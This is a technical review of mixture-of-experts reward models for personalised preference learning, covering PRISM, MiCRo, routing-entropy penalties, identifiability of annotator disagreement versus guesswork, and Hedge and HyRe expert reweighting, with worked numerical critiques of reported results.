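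Even a correct spread can represent either guesswork, if each label comes with a new draw from the normal distribution, or lasting disagreement inside the expert's group, if each person keeps the same draw. The model doesn't specify which. With a margin of 2 and spreads of 5, 61% of labels favour A in both cases. But a person who labelled the pair twice would contradict themselves 48% of the time with new draws, and only about 10% of the time with the same draw. Siththaranjan and colleagues used distributions of scores to represent hidden context, which includes who the annotator was.

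The paper's evidence about the spread concerns unfamiliar data. On average, the spread was 25% higher on RewardBench, which the researchers treat as outside the training distribution, than on HelpSteer2. A higher spread on new kinds of prompt is useful, but it reflects the model's uncertainty, and the annotators may have been quite certain. Showing that the spread tracks low-conviction judgements would require comparing it with signs of low conviction, such as abstentions or changed answers.

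The gate may also have little effect in practice. Zhou and colleagues plot the average spreads on an axis that ends at 0.45. If both spreads are 0.45, S is 1.08 and the gate reduces the gradient by about 7%. The paper also calls these numbers variances. If they are, the reduction would be about 14%. Individual pairs may have much larger spreads than the averages.

### Comparing one expert's score with another's

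In the second stage, PRISM freezes the experts and trains a router. It is a linear layer that reads the backbone's representation of the prompt, together with a stated criterion where the data include one. The router's weights g enter the probability of a preference as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ Σⱼ gₖ gⱼ Φ( (rₖ(A) − rⱼ(B)) / √(sₖ(A)² + sⱼ(B)²) )

Here r is an expert's mean score, s is its spread, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. The full formula also adds a tiny constant under the root for numerical stability. In effect, the model picks an expert to score A, independently picks an expert to score B, and predicts a preference for the response with the higher score. Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt may involve several criteria at once, and that the cross-expert terms give the router smoother gradients. But it would be odd for an annotator to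 judge one response for humour and the other for accuracy.

The cross-expert terms make sense only if all experts score on a common scale, and the first stage doesn't create one. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores from the same expert, so adding 5 to all of an expert's scores wouldn't change it. A linear head can produce such an offset from features that both responses to a prompt share.

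Suppose two experts agree that answer A is one point better than answer B. One scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the other scores A at 6 and B at 5. Every score has a spread of 0.3, and the router weights the experts equally.

| Expert scoring A | Expert scoring B | Scores compared | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 and 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 5 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 and 0 | 100% |

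The average is 75%, but it would be 99% if both experts used the scores 1 and 0. The router can also restore 99% by giving all the weight to either expert. An arbitrary offset can therefore train the router to concentrate its weight on one expert, even though the experts agree about the pair.

The formula also changes the probability computed from an expert's scores. The first stage applies the logistic function to the difference between the drawn scores, which allows for some inconsistency even when the spreads are small. The second stage assumes that the higher drawn score always wins. For an expert with a margin of 2 and spreads of 0.3, the probability for A rises from 87% in the first stage to almost 100% in the second. With spreads of 5, both formulas give 61%.

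Choosing an expert separately for each response also loses the connection between the scores one group gives to different responses. Consider again the three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. Suppose three experts learn the groups' rankings perfectly, score each ranking as 2, 1 and 0, and have equal spreads. Each response then gets a 2 from one expert, a 1 from another and a 0 from the third, so independent draws give 50% on every pair. Mixing each expert's own probabilities could have given the majority's choice two thirds. Even with correct experts, PRISM's second stage therefore has the same loss as a single score on this example.

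It is unclear how much these problems matter in practice. The router may learn to avoid them, and the ablations on prediction accuracy vary the number of experts but not the formula.

### The results and their sampling error

The table gives Zhou and colleagues' figures for the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. RM-Bench is another benchmark with one accepted answer per pair. On HelpSteer2 and RPR, both mixtures' routers had learned from examples with a stated criterion.

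| Test | Single score | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.32 | 78.30 | 79.10 |
| RPR | 65.94 | 82.18 | 83.23 |
| RewardBench | 89.91 | 90.22 | 91.76 |
| RM-Bench | 68.6 | 70.8 | 72.9 |

On RPR, both mixtures beat the single score by a wide margin, but the test is too small to rank them. *MiCRo* lists 699 RPR test pairs, so an accuracy of 0.83 has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.83 × 0.17/699), or 1.4 percentage points. PRISM's lead is smaller than that, at 1.05 points.

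The two averages also use different weights. PRISM's average counts every pair equally, while MiCRo's counts each of the nine attributes equally. If every pair counts equally for both, MiCRo gets 82.3% and the lead shrinks to 0.9 points, or about seven pairs.

Because both models are tested on the same pairs, the uncertainty in their difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. PRISM gets about 16 fewer pairs right on user-friendliness, 9 more on scientific rigour and 7 more on factual accuracy. Adding up the sizes of the differences for all nine attributes shows that exactly one model was right on at least 47 pairs. The standard error of the difference is therefore at least √47, or about seven pairs, which is as large as the lead.

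If the nine attributes count equally for both models, PRISM scores 83.8% and leads by 1.6 points. But in its ablation study, *MiCRo* reports a second RPR result, just over 84.1%, for the same number of examples with a stated criterion. The gap between MiCRo's two results is larger than the lead that Zhou and colleagues report.

A more basic problem with the HelpSteer2 comparison is that the two models were probably tested on different pairs. PRISM's accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers in the test sizes that *MiCRo* lists, such as 674 of 873 for helpfulness and 531 of 696 for coherence. The single-score figures, which Zhou and colleagues reprint from *MiCRo*, don't fit those sizes but do fit a much smaller test of about 719 pairs, with 145 of 185 correct for helpfulness and 56 of 81 for coherence. On a test that small, MiCRo's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points,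 twice PRISM's lead of 0.8. In addition, PRISM's five attribute scores average 78.9%, not the reported 79.1%.

RewardBench provides better evidence of an improvement. It has almost 3,000 pairs, so each model's standard error is only about half a point, and PRISM leads by 1.5 points. Most of the lead comes from the Chat Hard category, where PRISM scores 82.7% and MiCRo 75.4%. Differences in training data may explain part of the lead. Zhou and colleagues say that MiCRo learned from the same data as PRISM, but their category scores for MiCRo are identical to those in the *MiCRo* paper, where the heads learned from HelpSteer2 and a safety dataset, while PRISM's training data also include preference-700K. RewardBench accepts only one answer per pair, so its scores can't show whether a model separates disagreement from uncertainty.

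These results also don't show how much the spread contributes to accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tried four, eight and twelve experts, and all three versions beat the single score, but they tested a reward without the spread only when training a policy.

### Opposed experts

The clearest sign of separation in PRISM is how the experts' preferences correlate. On RPR, the eight experts form two blocks with strong negative correlations between them. Some experts do best on creativity, storytelling and humour, others on rigour and factual accuracy, and one does fairly well on nearly everything. On HelpSteer2, the experts form clusters with positive correlations.

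MiCRo's heads, which had no spreads, showed the same pattern. The opposed blocks therefore probably come from mixing probabilities on labels that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to reverse when the criterion changes. They are good evidence that PRISM can separate conflicting criteria, but they don't show that it can recognise a pair on which annotators guessed, because the RPR labels contain no human guesses.

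### What the labels leave open

Saravanan and colleagues prove that, with anonymous forced choices, it is impossible to tell from the labels on a pair which of the three cases at the start of this section applies. Their model gives each annotator a stable type z, which may reflect values, habits or a way of reading the task. An annotator of type z would decline to choose with probability a(z), and has an average label m(z) between −1 (always B) and +1 (always A). Since undecided people contribute nothing to the average, |m(z)| is at most 1 − a(z). The earlier quantities μ and τ are the mean and variance of m(z), and α is the mean of a(z).

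| What produces the 50/50 split | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General indifference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesswork | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the guesswork row, annotators do commit to an answer but would often pick the other one if asked again.

Labels of this kind determine only μ. The theorem's upper limit on τ, 1 − α − μ², holds because m(z)² is never larger than 1 − a(z), so its average is at most 1 − α. To show that every combination of τ and α within the theorem's limits can occur, Saravanan and colleagues build two populations with the same μ and α:

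- In one, everyone has the same type, so τ is 0.
- In the other, a share α never chooses, and everyone else always picks A or always picks B. This makes τ as large as possible.

Combining the two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between, and the labels look the same throughout.

A developer who always personalises is right when annotators have conflicting preferences but wrong when they are guessing. No other rule based only on these labels can reduce the total error.

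The theorem also makes an assumption that favors forced choices, namely that undecided people choose A or B with equal probability. Suppose 40% of annotators are undecided and always click the first answer, while those with a preference are split evenly. The first answer then gets 70% of the labels. If the developer doesn't know about this habit, the labels no longer determine even μ.

Telling firm camps, indifference and guesswork apart takes both repeated labels from the same person and an option to abstain. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that repeated labels alone separated only the firm camps from the other two cases, and abstentions alone separated only indifference.

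Separating people who find the answers equally good from people who can't compare them takes two buttons, because a single "no preference" button still combines them. Offering the abstention option twice also shows whether the same people tend to abstain each time. Even a perfectly measured τ doesn't explain why people differ, because a lasting difference in how annotators read the instructions counts toward it as much as a difference in values.

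### Whether PRISM escapes the theorem

PRISM makes assumptions that the theorem doesn't. Saravanan and colleagues allow annotators' behaviour on one pair to be unrelated to their behaviour on any other, whereas PRISM's experts score every response from the same backbone features. Evidence from many pairs could therefore help separate means from spreads on any one of them, as the identifiability results for mixtures with features suggest, but the separation would depend on the assumed form of the experts. If that form is wrong, PRISM will still return means and spreads, and a good fit to the labels won't reveal the error.

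The assumptions also fail to separate disagreement from uncertainty in an important case, when two experts have opposite margins and equal spreads. The first stage weights all experts equally, so these two together predict 50% on every pair, whatever the sizes of their margins and spreads. With margins of 2 and −2, the labels fit equally well whether the spreads are 0.3, which describes two fairly firm camps, or 5, which describes near-guesswork. If each expert stands for a group of people and each label has its own draw, a person asked twice would give different answers 22% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second. A modest set of repeated labels could therefore test PRISM's spreads directly, but Zhou and colleagues collected none.

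Asking annotators to judge by a stated criterion recovers some of the missing information. Suppose labels on a pair divide evenly overall, but 90% of annotators asked to judge clarity choose A, and 90% of those asked to judge creativity choose B. The average labels are then 0.8 and −0.8. If the criterion counts as part of an annotator's type, the variance of these averages, 0.64, is a lower limit for τ. General indifference also can't explain the even split, because at most 20% of responses under each criterion can come from undecided people. The 10% who chose the other answer could still be careless, undecided or firmly opposed, because the labels within each criterion are anonymous forced choices and the theorem still applies.

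PRISM uses only some of this information. It introduces the labels with a stated criterion in the second stage, after the means and spreads are frozen. These labels can therefore change which expert the router selects, but they cannot correct an expert that represents firm disagreement as uncertainty.

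## Keeping experts distinct and checking that they are

Training may produce experts that don't differ, even when the labels contain enough information to separate criteria or groups. In collapse, the router gives nearly all of its weight to the same expert on every prompt. The router can also weight all experts about equally on every prompt, which is called even routing, and if the experts also behave alike, the mixture amounts to one reward model stored several times. Either kind of failed mixture can predict labels about as accurately as a working one, so measuring accuracy alone won't detect the failure.

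### Two entropies

The scaled routing entropy of the weights g₁ to g_K on one prompt is

H(g) = −(Σₖ gₖ log gₖ) / log K

The normalized entropy of the expert weights is their entropy divided by the maximum possible for that number of experts. It is 0 when one expert has all the weight and 1 when all experts have equal weight. For two experts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.325/0.693, or 0.47.

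A builder needs to compute the entropy of the gating weights in two ways, because the average entropy per prompt and the entropy of the average weights can differ a lot. Suppose half of the prompts are legal questions and half are about cooking. If the gate sends every legal question to one expert and every cooking question to another, the average entropy per prompt is zero, but the entropy of the average weights is log 2, the maximum for two experts.

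| Router | Weights on legal prompts | Weights on cooking prompts | Average entropy per prompt | Entropy of the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the prompts | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Favours one expert | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Even | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first router looks like the second if one checks only the entropy per prompt, and like the third if one checks only the average weights. The gap between the two entropies is 0.53 for the first router and zero for the others. This gap is the mutual information between prompt and expert, which measures how much the choice of expert depends on the prompt.

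The gap does not show whether the experts differ, since a router could divide prompts perfectly between two identical heads. The correlation between two heads' margins over a set of response pairs does show this, and it is close to 1 for near-copies. Another check is to measure each expert's accuracy on each kind of prompt. Copies have about the same accuracy as each other on every kind. After a collapse, one expert is as accurate as the whole model, while the rest may be little better than guessing, because an expert with almost no weight learns almost nothing from the labels.

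Using more experts doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, a new way of conditioning the router raised average entropy from 0.24 to 0.54 without significantly changing accuracy.

### Penalties on the router

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues add three penalties to the loss that mixes probabilities. Two of them act on the router:

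- Local sparsity is the average entropy per prompt. Minimising it makes the router more decisive.
- Global balance is minus the entropy of the average weights in a training batch. Minimising it keeps all experts in use.

With a coefficient of 0.5 on each penalty, even routing adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the loss, and complete collapse adds 0 − 0 = 0. The first router in the table adds 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.27, and a router that sent each half of the prompts entirely to its own expert would add −0.5. Together, the penalties therefore favour routing that depends on the prompt.

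Neither penalty is enough alone, because sending every input to the same expert satisfies the sparsity penalty, and splitting every input evenly across the experts satisfies the balance penalty. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) used the same pair of penalties for images and text, and found that the sparsity penalty alone sent all text tokens to the same expert. It also stopped applying the balance penalty once the entropy of the average weights passed a threshold. This would help when groups are unequal in size, since a correct 75/25 split between two experts has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a penalty that always pushes towards 1 would move the weights away from that split.

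The penalty in *MiCRo*, by contrast, favours even weights on each individual prompt. For two experts, it is −0.35 under even routing but −0.16 for the first router in the table, so it raises the loss as the router gets better at separating legal from cooking prompts. Averaging the weights over prompts before taking the entropy removes this conflict, because experts can then specialise as long as each is used for some prompts in the batch.

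Developers of large language models met another form of this problem. Their usual balancing loss compares how many tokens each expert receives, and common training software computes it separately on each small portion of a batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that a portion containing only computer code then has to use all experts evenly. When they computed the balance over the whole batch, experts began to specialise by domain, and in one model the average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 8.17 to 8.04. Balancing over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than one portion, gave almost the same result, so the improvement came from the variety of the text and hardly depended on the number of tokens. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight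 scripts, so they knew in advance a sensible way to divide the text among experts. Across 98 configurations, how much text they balanced over mattered far more than the balancing method.

Reward models route whole prompts, and their batches can be small. Wang and colleagues trained with batches of 16 and, in some experiments, 20 experts. Even if every prompt in a batch went to a different expert, the entropy of the average weights would be only log 16 / log 20, or 0.93, of its maximum. The balance penalty would therefore favour splitting some prompts between experts. Using a running average of the weights over several batches would avoid this.

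### A penalty on similar experts

The third penalty acts on the heads. For every two heads, it takes the correlation between their margins over the batch, squares it, and averages the results:

diversity penalty = average over i < j of corr(mᵢ, mⱼ)²

Correlation ignores scale, so the penalty still applies in full when one head's scores are double another's. Squaring also removes the sign, which is a serious drawback for conflicting preferences. If one group weights the features by β and another by −β, their heads have a correlation of −1, and the penalty is as large as for exact copies. With a coefficient of 2, which Wang and colleagues used on Reddit data, two exactly opposed heads would add 2 to the loss, while predicting 50% for every label gives a loss of only 0.69. The penalty is lower for experts with unrelated preferences than for experts with opposite ones. *MiCRo*'s opposed camps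 on RPR would have incurred a large penalty. A builder who expects opposed groups could penalise only positive correlations, but the experiments used only the squared version.

### Five experts on Reddit

Wang and colleagues compared three mixtures with the same backbone and data. The conventional one has no penalties, the second uses *MiCRo*'s penalty, and the "sparse" one uses all three penalties described above. The Reddit data consist of questions and pairs of answers, with a label for the answer users liked more. The researchers grouped 16 forums into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories, but did not use these categories to train the five experts. They then labeled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which its weight was highest.

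Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is an expert's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| | Single head | Conventional | MiCRo | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy per prompt | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
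| Correlation between heads | – | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Purity | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation (points) | – | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

The conventional and MiCRo mixtures clearly spread weight evenly across similar experts, while the sparse mixture usually gave most of the weight to one expert. For example, it gave the professional expert a weight of 0.989 on a question from a condo owner threatened with legal action. It also divided academic questions more finely than the categories did, sending a question about electron shells mainly to one academic expert and a question about the history of philosophy mainly to the other.

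Purity should be compared with a baseline because academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with that label would have a purity of 41% even if it received prompts at random. Purity depends only on the ranking of prompts by weight, so a router whose weights range from 0.199 to 0.201 could have a purity of 100%, even though such small differences would hardly affect any score.

The accuracy of each expert gives a more detailed view. The next table comes from a single run of the sparse model.

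| Expert and its category | Academic | Professional | Cooking | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, academic | 65.8% | 58.9% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| 1, academic | 67.6% | 52.3% | 61.7% | 56.3% |
| 2, professional | 62.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 66.3% |
| 3, cooking | 55.9% | 52.3% | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| 4, fiction | 69.5% | 68.8% | 59.8% | 68.3% |

The cooking expert is a specialist by any standard. The "fiction" expert is the best on three of the four categories, so it looks more like a good general model that happens to receive the fiction prompts. Yet every expert has a positive specialisation score, even the two academic experts that the fiction expert outperforms on academic questions. The score compares each expert with the average of all five, and the weak experts lower that average.

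Wang and colleagues attribute the sparse model's lower accuracy mainly to the router, which gave the fiction expert only about a quarter of the weight on academic and professional questions. The table supports this explanation, but the losses reported by category don't match the overall loss. Weighted by the number of test pairs, the category losses average 4.0 points relative to the single head, while the paper reports an overall loss of 0.9. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The sparse model trails the conventional one by 2.7 points in the three-run averages, but by only 1.1 in the single run used to compare penalties. With 1,497 test pairs, the accuracy from one run has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

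### Removing one penalty at a time

The researchers trained 27 versions of the Reddit model with different coefficients, one run each. The table shows eight of them, with the coefficients in the order sparsity, balance, diversity.

| Coefficients | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights | Head correlation | Purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 74.4% | −1.0 | 70.7% |
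| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 54.8% | −0.6 | 70.2% |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 43.2% | −0.3 | 71.2% |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 70.0% | 0.5 | 71.1% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 43.2% | 0.1 | 71.4% |
| 0, 0.5, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 49.2% | −0.1 | 71.5% |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 92.0% | 1.4 | 70.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 5.8 | 69.6% |

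Sparsity alone led to collapse and balance alone led to even routing, as the calculation above suggests. Less obviously, the diversity penalty alone also led to collapse. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves a theorem that may explain this: once experts differ even mildly, the ordinary mixture loss already favours decisive routing. The router gives more weight to the better expert, which learns more and gets further ahead. If one expert is slightly better on most prompts, making the heads differ could start this process, and there is no balance penalty to stop it.

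With sparsity and balance terms but no diversity penalty, the routing looks excellent, but the heads have a correlation of 0.78 and hardly differ in accuracy, so the router is dividing prompts among near-copies. The highest purity in all 27 runs, 92.0%, came from a collapsed model. Its sparsity coefficient was twice its balance coefficient, so routing prompts evenly added 0.5 to the loss, while collapse added nothing.

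Six of the eight runs that used all three penalties avoided collapse. In those six, specialisation ranged from 3.3 to 5.8 points and purity from 47% to 86%, and the settings behind the main result gave the highest purity. The penalties therefore seem fairly reliable at making experts differ, but how well the experts match recognisable topics depends on tuning. Wang and colleagues list the extra tuning as a limitation.

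### Twenty experts on mixed data

The second experiment used 36,000 training pairs from preference-700K and 20 experts. This dataset has no known categories, so a language model described each expert using the 20 prompts on which that expert had the most weight. A second model judged whether other prompts fitted the description, and "fidelity" is the correlation between those judgements and the router's weights. Specialisation here is measured by comparing accuracy on the 10% of prompts where an expert has the most weight.

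| | Accuracy | Fidelity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 83.5% | – | – |
| Conventional | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| MiCRo | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.0 |
| Sparse | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.1 |

The sparse experts' advantage is large, reaching 32 points for the expert on competition mathematics. But three experts all received requests for advice or suggestions, and the weights of two of them had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 with the weight of the third. Two other experts both received harmful requests, and their weights also rose and fell almost together. The diversity penalty can't prevent this duplication because it compares only the heads' margins, not the experts' weights.

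The sparse model also had the highest specialisation with an 8-billion-parameter backbone and on data from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. But on LMArena, all three mixtures were three to four points less accurate than a single head. Specialisation fell steadily as the number of experts increased from 10 to 50, while fidelity rose until 30 experts and then levelled off.

Five people with at least a master's degree in computer science, linguistics or a related field rated samples of the experts. They found the sparse model's groups of prompts more coherent than those of the other mixtures, a statistically significant difference. Its descriptions also got the highest ratings, but not by a significant margin. The raters saw prompts without responses, so they could judge only whether an expert's prompts belonged together.

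### Changing the weights by hand

A more direct test is to change an expert's weight and see which preferences change. Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on RPR with the criterion written into every prompt. They then removed the criterion from the test prompts and set the experts' weights by hand. To find the expert for each attribute, such as clarity, they took the 100 validation prompts where each expert's weight was highest and chose the expert whose prompts most often stated that attribute. They raised that expert's weight from 0 to as much as 1 and shrank the other weights in proportion.

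Giving the chosen expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the sparse model got wrong without it. Averaged over the different weights, the correction rate was 4.2 points higher than that of the strongest baseline. A 60% rate is only modestly above chance, because an expert that guessed at random would correct half of the wrong pairs. But random guessing would also make half of the right pairs wrong, and the researchers report that the sparse model made few of them wrong. Even randomly chosen experts changed many of the model's preferences, so part of the effect comes from having experts that differ.

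This is the audit's best evidence that an expert's role matches its description. The roles here are criteria, which the router could learn because the training prompts stated them. The sparse experts also adapted better to a criterion from a few examples, which the next section covers.

### Which prompts an expert gets and how it judges

The weights show which prompts an expert handles, but not which responses it prefers. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of their own audit in *Beyond Routing Weights* and propose multiplying an expert's weight by the size of its margin instead. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a margin of −2. Their contributions to the averaged reward are 0.09 and −0.2, so the expert with the smaller weight decides the result. Routing entropy would be misleading here because it ignores the margins.

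The follow-up also measures how often an expert and the whole model prefer the same response, and how often removing the expert changes the model's choice. Both checks use the examples that rank highest for that expert. On Reddit data, a mixture without penalties had 99.8% agreement, and removing an expert changed 0.02% of choices. High agreement can therefore mean that all the experts are the same, so removing one makes no difference.

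The follow-up also casts doubt on how well the Reddit result scales. With five experts, an expert in the sparse model was 5.1 points more accurate than the others on its highest-weighted prompts. That advantage fell to 2.8 points with ten experts, and with twenty the expert was slightly less accurate than the others. Applying the three penalties to the contributions instead of the weights gave an advantage of 6.2 points with twenty experts. The routing weights had produced descriptions like "asks for legal advice", while the contributions produced some like "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", which is closer to a criterion because it describes a preference between responses. *Beyond Routing Weights* cautions, however, that its measures can't prove that the experts match any true structure in the preferences.

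### Topics, criteria and people

On the Reddit data and preference-700K, the audit's experts correspond to topics and tasks that a reader could recognise from the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which follows from using a router whose only input is the prompt.

A sparse mixture can get excellent results on every measure in the audit even when the population has no conflicting preferences to separate. Suppose everyone agreed that mathematical answers should be correct and jokes should be funny, and nobody disagreed about any particular pair. The mixture could still send mathematics to one expert and jokes to another, with decisive and balanced routing, uncorrelated margins, perfect purity and strong specialisation.

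Real datasets make the confusion harder to detect. The users who vote on legal answers are probably different people from those who vote on science fiction, so an expert for one forum may reflect its topic, its community or both. Each label comes from a total of likes, which hides disagreement among the voters. Preference-700K includes Reddit likes, GPT-4 ratings, and the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels of HH-RLHF, so the topic may reveal the source dataset and with it the labelling method. An expert for harmful requests may therefore have learned a topic, a criterion or one dataset's labelling rules.

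The same measures can also miss real separation. *MiCRo*'s heads on RPR had sharply opposed preferences, but a builder selecting for low routing entropy and low squared correlations would probably have rejected them. The signs of the correlations and each head's accuracy on each criterion would have shown that the heads were useful.

A builder can run the checks below on held-out data, but none of them can rule out that the experts separate only topics. Ruling that out requires pairs on which identified people disagree.

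| Check | Warning sign | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per prompt and entropy of the average weights | Both near 0 or both near 1 | Collapse, and routing that ignores the prompt |
| Correlation of margins for every two heads, keeping the sign | Close to 1 | Duplicate heads |
| Accuracy of every expert on every category | The same everywhere, or one expert best at nearly everything | Experts that differ in name only |
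| Purity, compared with the largest category's share | Close to that share | Routing unrelated to the known categories |
| Weight multiplied by margin, and removal of each expert | Removal changes almost nothing | Experts with no influence on the result |
| Weights changed by hand | As many pairs spoiled as corrected | A description that doesn't match the expert's behaviour |
| Several training runs with different seeds | A different division each time | A structure that depends on the random start |

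## Setting the router for a person or a stated criterion

A router that reads only the prompt can't treat two people who send the same prompt differently, however distinct its experts are. A developer can also give the router a criterion the user states, the user's past choices, or an identifier for the user.

### What each input can resolve

| Router's input | Can it resolve a conflict between criteria? | Can it resolve a conflict between people? |
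|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only if the kind of prompt reveals the criterion | No |
| Stated criterion | Yes, if some weighting of the heads fits the criterion | Only where people can put the difference into words |
| Past choices | Yes, if the user made them by the criterion that applies now | Yes, given enough choices |
| Annotator identifier | No, if the same person changes criterion | Yes, for people who have labelled before |

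An identifier only lets the developer look up a person's earlier choices, and a new user has none. A stated criterion works from the first message, but two people who both ask for a clear answer get the same weights, even if one wants short sentences and the other wants worked examples. Their past choices could show this difference, but those choices also reflect the task. Somebody who picked plain answers for a school newsletter may want jokes in a birthday speech.

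Developers can also give the router facts about the user, such as age or country. Wu and Bodhwani think such attributes are best used to define and audit a population, because opinions vary so much within a group. If 60% of a country's users prefer blunt answers, a router given only the country must give the other 40% the same weights, which repeats the averaging problem within a smaller group.

### The Hedge update

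The second stage of *MiCRo* keeps the heads frozen and retrains the router on labels that come with a stated criterion. The researchers put the criterion in front of the prompt. This stage uses Hedge, an online learning algorithm that keeps a weight for each predictor and lowers the weights of those that predict badly.

Take one labelled pair. Let pₖ be the probability that head k gives to the label, and ωₖ the head's current weight. Hedge chooses the new weights fₖ that minimise

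Σₖ fₖ (−log pₖ) + τ Σₖ fₖ log(fₖ / ωₖ)

The first sum is the heads' average loss under the new weights. The second measures how far the new weights have moved from the old ones, and the temperature τ sets how much that movement costs. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights summing to one, gives

fₖ = ωₖ pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ ωⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose two heads have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27 to the label. At a temperature of 1, the new weights are 0.88/1.15 and 0.27/1.15, or about 0.77 and 0.23. These weights follow from Bayes' rule and are the heads' responsibilities for the label, computed as they are when training the mixture.

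The researchers used much lower temperatures, 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR. The table shows the effect for the same two heads and for two that hardly differ.

| Temperature | Heads at 0.88 and 0.27 | Heads at 0.51 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

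At 0.001, a lead of one percentage point is enough to take nearly all the weight.

These weights are the router's training targets. Over ten passes through the data, the router learns to predict them from the prompt and the criterion, without the responses or the label. At the start of each pass, the method recomputes the targets, using the router's latest output as ωₖ. At a temperature of 1, this would be the alternating method for training mixtures, with the heads held fixed. At 0.001, ωₖ hardly matters, and each target puts nearly all its weight on the head that best fits one preference.

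The head that fits a single pair best has the largest margin in the right direction, but it may not be the most reliable head across pairs. Suppose that, for some criterion, head 1 has a margin of 10 on 60 pairs and −10 on the other 40, while head 2 has a margin of 3 on all 100. The low-temperature targets assign 60 pairs to head 1 and 40 to head 2. If the router can't distinguish these two groups, it learns weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On the 40 pairs that head 1 gets wrong, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of only 0.38, although head 2 alone would get every pair right. Repeated updates at a temperature of 1 would move all the weight to head 2.

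### Adding up a user's choices first

HyRe avoids this problem by adding up each head's errors before it sets any weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train an ensemble of heads on the same preference pairs, each with its own Bradley-Terry loss. A fixed random network added to each head's output helps to keep the heads different. A new user then labels a few pairs, and the weight of head k is proportional to

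exp(−number of the user's pairs that head k gets wrong)

If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. These weights stay the same for all of the user's prompts. A hundred heads add only 0.03% to the parameter count of a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

Lee and colleagues also tried the log loss that MiCRo uses. On one set of prompts that a model should refuse, ten labelled pairs raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe counted errors, but only to 62.3% with the log loss. The log loss has no upper limit, so one odd label can reduce a good head's weight almost to zero. Temperatures of 0.1 or below also hurt, because they put all the weight on a single head and further examples then helped little.

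MiCRo combines the log loss with temperatures at least a hundred times lower than that. The comparison isn't exact, because MiCRo's router learns from hundreds of separate targets and can smooth out a few bad ones, while HyRe has one set of weights per user. *MiCRo* includes ablations on the number of heads and the number of labelled examples, but not on the temperature, so they don't show how much the low setting hurts or helps.

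### MiCRo with fifty examples per attribute

The researchers gave the router 50 examples per attribute, each with a stated criterion, for a total of 450 for RPR and 250 for HelpSteer2. The static mixture in the table keeps its first-stage weights. For the last two rows, the researchers trained the heads on one dataset and tested on another.

| Heads trained on | Tested on | Single head | Static mixture | MiCRo |
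|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.94% | 78.36% | 82.18% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.32% | 75.98% | 78.30% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.04% | 79.02% | 81.05% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.53% | 78.38% | 81.33% |

The 16-point gain in the first row is much larger than the others, mainly because the single head in that row performs so poorly. Its training labels reverse when the criterion changes, but it was not shown the criterion, so it mostly followed the creative preferences that were more common in its training data.

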